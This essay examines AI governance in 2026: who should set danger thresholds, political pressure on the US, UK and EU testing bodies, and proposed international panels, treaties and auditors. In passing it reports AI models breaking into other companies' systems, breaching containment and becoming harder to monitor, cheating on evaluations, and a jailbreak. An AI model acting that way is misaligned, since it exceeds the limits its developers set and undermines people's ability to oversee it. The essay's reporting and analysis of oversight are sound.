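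Raman and colleagues want developers, governments, academics and civil society to work out thresholds together, with a margin of safety for what the tests might miss. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon than precise ones late. They also point out that a threshold based on a model's abilities already reflects a decision about how much risk to tolerate, though that decision may not be explicit. Nicholas Caputo, an Oxford researcher, suggests in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) that an AI system could research and propose a threshold under clear instructions, but an accountable human might still have to decide whether to adopt it.

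Supporters of red lines set by a third party, such as a regulator or a standards body, can cite a survey of experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that the risk would be effectively reduced by third-party red lines that immediately halt development or deployment when crossed.

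This support is weaker than it sounds. The survey did not ask who should set the lines, so an expert who wanted developers to set them could also have agreed. Participants had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which removes the main practical objections. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 replied, and only about six of those 76 worked in industry. Respondents were also more enthusiastic about having outsiders audit models before release, which 62 to 87 per cent thought would work.

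A larger panel might give a more representative answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, and 214 completed all three. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. This shows how unsure each expert is, which a yes-or-no question would conceal. But two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent may still disagree about whether society should accept it.

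### Whose experts?

An independent panel would need to know how models behave before release, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues note that outside testers need both access to a model and the developer's permission. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and campaigners asked for legal protection for people who test models in good faith. The committee that judged requests for methyl bromide similarly depended on the applicants for information about their crops.

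METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that this review would only check for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If METR had refused these terms, the public would have known less about both models.

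The laboratory trial had a looser connection to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped pay for it and had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI, so it is hard to see how a funder could have influenced the result. The field is also small, and one of the trial's two senior authors works at METR.

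Experts outside the companies have commitments too. The survey on red lines has a lead author from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 organised a public call to pause the training of the most powerful models. A panel that excluded everyone with a stake in the outcome would lose many of the people who understand the subject.

### Should developers set their own levels?

Developers can make a good case. They see a model months before anyone else and can test it during training. They can also act at once, as OpenAI did the morning after it reached its August conclusion. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, did not exist for most of the year in which the Commission meant to rely on its alerts. Developers will also sometimes accept a loss. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested stronger protections.

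The main objection to letting developers decide when a model is too dangerous is that they can be honest about the evidence and still act too late. If a company delays a safe model, it loses sales. If it releases a dangerous one, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose the public regards a missed danger as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that a regulator should act at a 10 per cent chance of danger. A developer that bears all of the loss from a false alarm but only a ninth of the harm from a missed danger would, by the same reasoning, wait until the chance reached 50 per cent. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one without making anybody safer.

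The developers' advantage is also greatest in running and scoring the tests. Their engineers know better than any official how to get a model to perform at its best, and probably which safeguards will work. They have no comparable expertise in deciding how many deaths count as severe, or how much pandemic risk the public should accept in return for a better model.

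## How have AI expert bodies fared under political pressure?

Governments need experts who work for the public if they do not want to rely on developers to judge their own models. The United States and Britain each have a small government unit that tests advanced models, and the European Union has a Scientific Panel that advises the Commission. All three had urgent work in 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. The American unit had to do that work while the White House forced out a director, restricted the unit's publications and gave part of its role to security agencies.

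### The director who lasted four days

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, and no statute defined its duties. In 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration wanted it to focus on innovation rather than safety, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, but CAISI still tested models before release.

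Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US AI-testing unit in April 2026, and the White House forced him out after four days. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some officials thought Burns lost his job because of that feud, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. He had hardly had time to produce a finding that anyone could object to. A government might reasonably worry about a chief tester who used to work for a company he would test, but Burns could have stayed out of Anthropic's cases, as members of the American vaccine committee used to abstain when they had a conflict of interest.

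### What the centre stopped publishing

In May White House officials told the centre, now under Chris Fall, to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The officials were preparing Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies, one of them the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also set a secret threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before its first release to selected partners.

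The NSA's director helps set this threshold and also decides which models exceed it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. In British monetary policy, by contrast, the Chancellor sets the target and the Bank of England only applies it.

About a week after the order, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. According to unnamed sources, the halt was to last while the government put the order into effect. On the record, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI policy and were working closely together. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing.

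There is a good argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help somebody repeat the attack. The centre also continued to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies, and it has a role in the new system of testing before release.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, dates Congress's first questions about the missing reports to August, and such news reports can make the halt look later than it was. Democrats took up the matter in August. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship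 in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan of July 2025 had called for the centre to publish such findings where appropriate.

Publication did not stop completely either. On 23 July the American centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The assessment did not name the American models, so readers could not tell which of them was best at breaking into computers.

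In October Scale AI published a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions test how models handle requests that could serve either a useful or a harmful purpose. Scale tried them on about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised the possible danger. So the centre could still help build public tests and criticise a Chinese model in public, but its own published judgement of particular American models seems to have disappeared in June.

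### Eighteen days in June

Three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked export power against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A letter from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes what happened. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

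The department did not disclose its security concern at first. The senators described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. People who test models are best placed to judge whether a particular jailbreak can be fixed and how much it lets an attacker do. The centre, which was in the same department that issued the order, had such people.

The experts seem to have had little influence. Officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, his staff apparently tested it days before Anthropic switched it off, and he held technical meetings with the company afterwards. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, while others pushed for terms that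 suited the industry better.

Transformer relies partly on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check its conclusion because the centre's results are secret. Officials overrode the testers if the testers considered the jailbreak trivial, but may have followed their advice for the first two weeks if the testers considered it serious. Fisheries scientists publish their advice, so outsiders can measure how far European ministers exceed it, but nobody outside the government can make a similar comparison for Mythos 5.

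The senators accepted that the department may have had a real security concern. They objected to the lack of a public standard and asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable danger. They also argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will still be available next week may choose a Chinese one.

### Closer to the White House

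Fall confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after three months. Khanna writes in one passage of his letter that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, but other accounts describe a resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

On 29 September Trump ordered government agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition covered the same technologies as before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming is weak evidence of hostility towards the centre, because it followed from a government-wide order. Dinner (2026) describes NASA officials rushing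 to make the same change in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

The planned change in reporting line matters more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

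On 8 November the Associated Press (AP), citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the arrangement The Information had described. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. The June events partly support the second view, since most of the people who decided about Mythos 5 were in or near the White House and the testers were not. But an informal reporting line leaves little record of who asked for a change to a finding, and with fewer published reports, outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change.

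The arrangement may not last long. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Leading developers have also promised the White House they will hire independent auditors, and the administration has not explained how government testing fits with the auditors' work.

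### Britain's institute

The British government has interfered with its testers too, though less. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Since then the institute has been able to continue testing, with much more money than its American counterpart.

Transformer puts the American centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the British budget at about eight times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

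The funding appears to have produced results. OpenAI's technical documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none found by the American centre. The comparison is imperfect, because the American testers may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish. In July AISI also shared its cyber test results for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

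The institute has good connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Closeness to the head of government counts as one of the British institute's strengths, while critics of the American centre regard it as a danger. This difference in views is reasonable, because the American testers moved closer to the White House after it had restricted their publications.

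Like the American centre, the institute has no legal power to demand a model, delay its release or fine its developer. So far it has still been able to test the leading models because developers have cooperated. Its findings can also help a company fix a flaw before customers discover it. The lack of powers would matter if the institute found a danger that was expensive to fix, because the developer could release the model anyway and ministers would have to persuade it to wait.

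The institute would remain partly dependent even with a statute. The American order of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals, including British officials. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under such an order would have to obey Washington and stay out of the British market.

### What the EU panel asked

Unlike the other two bodies, the Scientific Panel has a legal basis. The AI Act provides for it, though only as an adviser. The panel was about four months old when it held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported loss-of-control incidents, in which models acted outside the limits their developers had set.

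The Commission's AI Office was already using its new powers. On 29 August it had sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. It questioned leading developers about safety, security and outside testing, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

After the October meeting, the panel contributed questions to further requests, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the breach had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

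British testers can ask the same questions, but developers don't have to answer. A developer that ignores the Commission's request, or gives a misleading reply, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. Officials from the AI Office described their enforcement work so far, and members discussed the scope of their first projects, which cover model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five months after their appointment, the members were still deciding what to study. That is a normal pace for a committee of 60 people with other jobs, but developers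 released several major models in the same period.

Nobody has yet tested the panel by resisting one of its decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have refused to answer its questions, and the Commission mentioned no formal alert about a model in its account of the November meeting. A test might come if the panel issued an alert about a French company's model while France was asking for lighter rules, or about an American model during trade talks with Washington. The Commission would then have to side with either its scientists or a powerful government.

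Uuk describes an open letter in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask EU leaders to give the EU the ability to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. They point out that the strictest duties in the AI Act rest on what developers declare about themselves. Without a way to verify those claims, the panel can suggest good questions but has trouble telling whether developers' answers are true.

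### Law, money and people

The four-part test gives these results for the period up to early December 2026:

| | US centre | UK institute | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists with its powers | Yes, but security agencies lead the new classified testing | Yes | Yes, after six months |
| Keeps its method | Testing continues, publication restricted | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell | Still planning its first projects |
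| Others follow its results | Little sign of it in June | Developers publish its findings | Commission used its questions |
| Losers accept its authority | OpenAI wants it strengthened | Developers still cooperate | No losers yet |

OpenAI's support for the American centre is less significant than it looks, because a company could prefer the centre without expecting to obey it. The centre cannot stop a release, developers have worked with it for years, and the likely alternative is a security agency that tests in secret and might delay a launch. Anthropic, the main loser in June, was in dispute with the Commerce Department, not the testers.

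The White House met little resistance because no statute establishes the American centre or requires it to publish, so an instruction from officials was enough to stop publication. The British institute has no statute either, so the lack of one cannot explain why the American centre fared worse. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill on 25 June that would put the centre into law. Transformer says the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so some of the Democrats who wrote to the administration will now be in the majority. But unless a law also requires the centre to publish, officials could leave it in place and keep its reports secret.

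More money would not have prevented the halt either, since officials could have silenced a centre with ten times the budget just as easily. But the British testers probably found more partly because they had more money, and that may also be part of why companies value their work.

The host ministry may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning the public about an American product. The British institute belongs to a technology ministry with a similar interest in growth, yet ministers have not stopped it from publishing. The American centre's trouble came less from the Commerce Department than from White House officials who wanted some of its work. Lutnick may have made this easier by inviting two of them to help run it.

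Individuals had a large effect on both sides of the Atlantic. Burns lost his job, apparently because of where he had worked, and Cairncross was among the officials who stopped the reports. In Britain, some of the institute's influence depends on Leung's second job as an adviser to the prime minister, and a new prime minister could choose someone else. The panel's members are better protected from a change of leader because they have fixed terms and the law forbids them to take instructions.

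The three governments also had different things at stake. The British and European experts have mostly examined American and Chinese models, so their governments could publish a bad result or ask an awkward question without hurting a leading company at home. Only the American centre had to assess its own country's most advanced models while its government was quarrelling with the company that made them.

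## Which designs are proposed for AI panels, and what record stands behind them?

The American, British and European bodies that examine AI models each work for a single government or union. In the autumn of 2026 several governments proposed institutions that would work for many countries, while the White House and some California legislators turned to private auditors. Few of the proposals specify who could overrule the experts.

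### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve in a personal capacity for three years. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* names the panel's co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's panel, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN panel assesses the evidence once a year but may not prescribe policy.

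Like the scientists in Jeffrey's account, this panel only reports on the dangers and leaves the decisions to others, so nobody needs a power to overrule it. Even so, the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

### An institution that would call a meeting

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Australia, Canada and the European Commission. They want developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds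 are crossed" (quoted in Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

Under this plan, a dangerous test result would lead to a meeting of governments. The signatories did not say who would sit in the institution, what the thresholds would be or who would declare that a model had crossed one. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that such a declaration can depend on how the testers treat cheating. A duty to meet is still useful. The Montreal Protocol's members must regularly review their controls in light of their panels' reports, and they have repeatedly tightened those controls. But they can also make decisions that bind every member, and nobody has yet proposed that power for the AI institution.

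The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that American and Chinese officials had pledged further talks on AI safety the day before. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal that governments can move quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the body set up against money laundering in 1989. The United States helped found both.

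Britain and France did join the next attempt. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. They promised to develop common evaluation methods and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026). National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. The signatories did not agree to create a new international body, only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration does not specify who would decide when that is. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

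### Canada's stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, have been promoting a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB makes non-binding recommendations and reviews whether its members carry them out. In September Solomon said the new board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

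That differs from the job of the FSB, which leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. A board that tested models itself would need its own engineers, secure computers and access to unreleased products. A board that copied the FSB would instead check how well national institutes tested models, and several of its members would first have to build a capable institute. Canada does not seem to have said which kind of board it wants, who would sit on it or whether a bad result would stop a release.

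The board did not exist in early December 2026. On 3 December, days after an attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said "we need to set something up very quickly" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, according to Global News (2026). The same day, he announced $2 million for cyber defence research at Canada's AI safety institute.

Britain has a rival plan. It will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Before the G20's meeting in Miami, the British AI Security Institute is to publish details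 of new international standards for discussion. So British experts would write the first draft, and governments would decide what to keep. The G20 works by consensus, so any member could refuse.

### The American objection

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reported. He had also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

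A better argument for his position is that most of the leading developers are American, so American companies and investors would bear much of the cost of a strict international limit, while the governments voting for it would bear little. American officials would also have to trust foreign inspectors with national security secrets. Codex gives each country one vote, and its narrow majorities on hormones and ractopamine did not persuade the governments that lost. The United States would have at least as much reason to ignore an AI standard that others had adopted against its will.

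Other countries could go ahead without Washington. The EU already requires American developers to answer its questions if they want to sell in Europe, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not. But this works best for models already on sale. The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington can block foreign testers, as well as customers, from using a new model.

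### Treaties that would ban large training runs

Some researchers want much stronger powers than any government has proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections under an Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China and could add other members. The parties could change the limits after the treaty took effect.

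*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving experts more direct power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of every model above a compute threshold and could pause development of any model whose risk they judged unacceptable. In one of the earlier drafts the paper reviews, governments would instead keep control of the threshold and meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it.

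The drafters agree on compute as the measure but not on the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four name a level above which training would be illegal, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, while the other four leave it open. The 10²⁵ limit, proposed by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), is the same level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. They accept that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues, who propose 10²⁴, say that their numbers are guesses and that they chose low ones because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times their limit.

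No technical body could hold such a limit against a major power that wanted to exceed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in devices that enforce agreed rules. But a country that makes its own chips could stop including the devices, so governments would have to keep renegotiating the thresholds. The Transfer Committee of the 1920s is a discouraging precedent. It could stop a great power's payments from leaving the country, but governments abolished it within six years when they wanted a different bargain. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They cite arms control agreements only to show that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures would succeed here.

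### Auditors that developers pay

Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with private evaluators of AI. SB 813 would originally have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The attorney general would have approved each organisation's plan and could have withdrawn its designation. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

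The federal version is looser. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Under it, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers a White House document with a similar purpose a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

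An auditor can start work sooner than a treaty body and may know more about models than a civil servant. But because the accord is voluntary, the client can overrule an auditor who finds a danger. A market of certifiers has the further weakness that strict certifiers lose business if developers can choose between them. Bank supervisors in London and Paris softened their trading rules under similar pressure, so that banks there would not lose business to New York. The attorney general's power to withdraw a designation was meant to prevent this, but it would have worked only if someone in that office could tell a lenient audit from a good one.

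### The goal and the question

All of these bodies would be stronger if elected politicians had first defined their purpose. British ministers chose the 2 per cent inflation target, so when inflation missed it in 2026, the Bank of England's governor had to explain the miss but not defend the target. NICE's new cost limit shows the risk that ministers may choose a number to please a trading partner and that it may not fit the evidence, though voters at least know who chose it. Legislators have mostly not defined such a purpose in AI laws. The EU's legislators wrote a definition of high-impact capabilities that can justify either raising or lowering the threshold, and left the Commission to work out which they intended.

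Experts also do better with a narrow question, provided it is the one people are arguing about. The methyl bromide committee had to say how many tonnes a particular crop needed, and a grower who disagreed could dispute the dose or the acreage. JECFA's question about hormone residues was just as narrow, but its answer could not end a dispute that was also about surplus beef and public distrust. For AI, "How much compute did this company use?" is narrow enough, but "Is this model too dangerous?" is too broad unless legislators specify the task, the scoring rule and the level of risk they will accept.

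### Results that stand unless somebody rejects them

The base closure lists are the best evidence for letting a panel's recommendations take effect by default. Each list would take effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole, and all five took effect. In France, drug experts' recommendations did nothing until a minister acted, and ministers left hundreds of drugs on the drug list that the experts thought had too little benefit.

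The rule protects a list better than it protects the commission that produced it. Congress never rejected a list, but after 2005 it declined to authorise another commission. An AI panel with a permanent statute would not need this reauthorisation, but its opponents could attack it at any time.

No AI panel now has the power to set binding standards. California's Department of Technology, for example, can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. If state law instead let those definitions take effect after 90 days unless both houses voted against them, a legislator who wanted to help one company would have to persuade a majority in public. The same rule is weaker in a treaty, because a government that dislikes the result can leave.

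### Terms and money

Staggered terms are supposed to stop one government from choosing a whole panel. The American vaccine committee had them, and Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in a day. Federal Reserve governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, but a president may legally remove them only for cause, and the courts have so far kept Lisa Cook in office. Staggered terms therefore seem to do little without protection from dismissal and a judge willing to enforce it.

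Members of the EU's panel are protected from dismissal, but their terms are not staggered. All 60 terms will presumably end in June 2028, when the Commission could replace every member without dismissing anyone. It could easily fix this by giving half of the next panel a longer first term.

Secure funding has a similarly mixed record. The Federal Reserve funds itself from its own income, so Congress can't punish an unpopular rate rise by cutting the Fed's budget. A 2002 law gave FASB, the American accounting board, income from a levy on listed companies, but the board still changed its fair-value rules within weeks in 2009 because Congress was threatening to legislate. Independent income protects a body from hostile budget decisions but from little else. That protection may still matter for AI, where testers need expensive computers and compete with developers for staff.

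### Reasons and emergencies

European ministers still set catch limits above the scientists' published advice, but publishing the advice at least let Carpenter and colleagues measure the gap and name the countries that gained most. Nobody outside the American government can make the same check on the June order against Anthropic's models.

A panel cannot publish a full report if it would explain how to break into a network. It could still publish the level a model reached, how its members voted and their general reasons, and disclose the method only in a closed session of a legislative committee. The Paris signatories' promise to publish non-sensitive findings would cover some of this, depending on who decides what is sensitive.

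Governments will want a way to set a panel aside in an emergency, and it is safer to write one into the law than to have ministers improvise. The British Treasury, for example, has an emergency power over interest rates, but any order under it lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, and after three months in any case. No government has used the power, perhaps partly because of these time limits, so it is hard to say whether they work.

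The one-year exemptions for methyl bromide are better evidence for time limits, since the exempted amount fell almost to zero. Hoover's moratorium on reparations is evidence against them. It was meant to last one year, but Germany never resumed regular payments. A deadline helps only if the old rule returns automatically when nobody acts, and if the parties can still tolerate that rule.

### A threshold that updates itself

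Suppose legislators decide to cover every AI model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known training run, and ask a panel to work out the number once a year. The legislators have chosen the goal, which is to watch the most advanced developers, and the factor of ten. The panel has only to find the largest run and divide:

threshold = largest known training run / 10.

If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the threshold becomes 2.5 × 10²⁶. This happens without a new law, and the number of companies covered should stay small. The EU's fixed threshold covers more models every year while the Commission considers whether to change it.

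The flaw is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Scher and colleagues put the improvement at a factor of three a year, based on the same research by Epoch AI that found the compute needed for a given ability halving every eight months. The last row of the table follows a model exactly as capable as one on the threshold today:

| FLOP | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
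| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |
| Threshold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| Compute needed for today's threshold ability | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

After one year, a developer could build that model with a fifteenth of the law's compute threshold, and after two years with less than a two-hundredth. If the model could help someone make a weapon today, it still could in two years, when many more companies could afford to build it and none would have to report it.

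Legislators could instead tell the panel to cover every model at least as capable as those now at the threshold. The compute threshold would then fall by a factor of three each year, to about 2 × 10²³ after five years. That is close to the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the rules might cover hundreds of models. The panel's task would also be harder, because it would have to estimate how fast algorithms were improving, and developers could reasonably dispute its estimate.

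The word "known" is another weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU's rules nor Biden's order had an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. If the company with the largest run claims 10²⁷ FLOP when it used 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold doubles to 10²⁶, and the company's second model, trained with 8 × 10²⁵, escapes regulation, along with several of its rivals' models. Leaving out a secret military run would instead keep the threshold too low. The panel would need powers to inspect records before anyone could trust its calculation.

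### Insulated from whom?

Critics of independent agencies object that each of these protections also shields experts from the public. A panel whose members nobody can dismiss, whose budget nobody can cut and whose results take effect by default may be wrong for years before voters can correct it. Even Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who favoured independent agencies, wrote in a passage quoted by Landwehr and Wood that "redistributive decisions can only be legitimated by the will of the majority". He thought a policy that makes everyone better off could instead earn acceptance by its results.

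By that standard, experts could calculate the self-updating threshold but probably should not choose the factor of ten, which determines which companies carry the burden. The treaty plans have a bigger problem, because a network of institutes that could pause a company's work would be deciding who may compete, who loses a job and how long patients wait for a drug that AI might have helped to find. How much to give up to avoid a disputed risk is the kind of question Majone left to majorities, though the network's supporters would say that extinction is worse than any of these effects.

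Landwehr and Wood reply that independence and accountability need not conflict. They consider a body accountable if it has to explain its conduct to somebody who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A panel that survives such questioning may be more credible than one that never faced it. They recommend that governments be able to revise an expert body's powers, that people debate its design openly, and that the body justify its decisions in public.

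For the panel in the example, this would mean publishing the training run it used and the evidence for the run's size, hearing objections from developers, and sending its chair before the legislature every year. Legislators who thought the threshold too strict could change the factor from ten to five.

The difficulty with consequences is that any power to correct a panel can also be used to punish it. Kennedy also spoke of public confidence when he dismissed the vaccine committee. A statute can at least separate correction from punishment by letting legislators change next year's factor while forbidding anyone to remove a member over this year's number. Whether the ban on removal holds would depend on the courts, as it has for the Federal Reserve.
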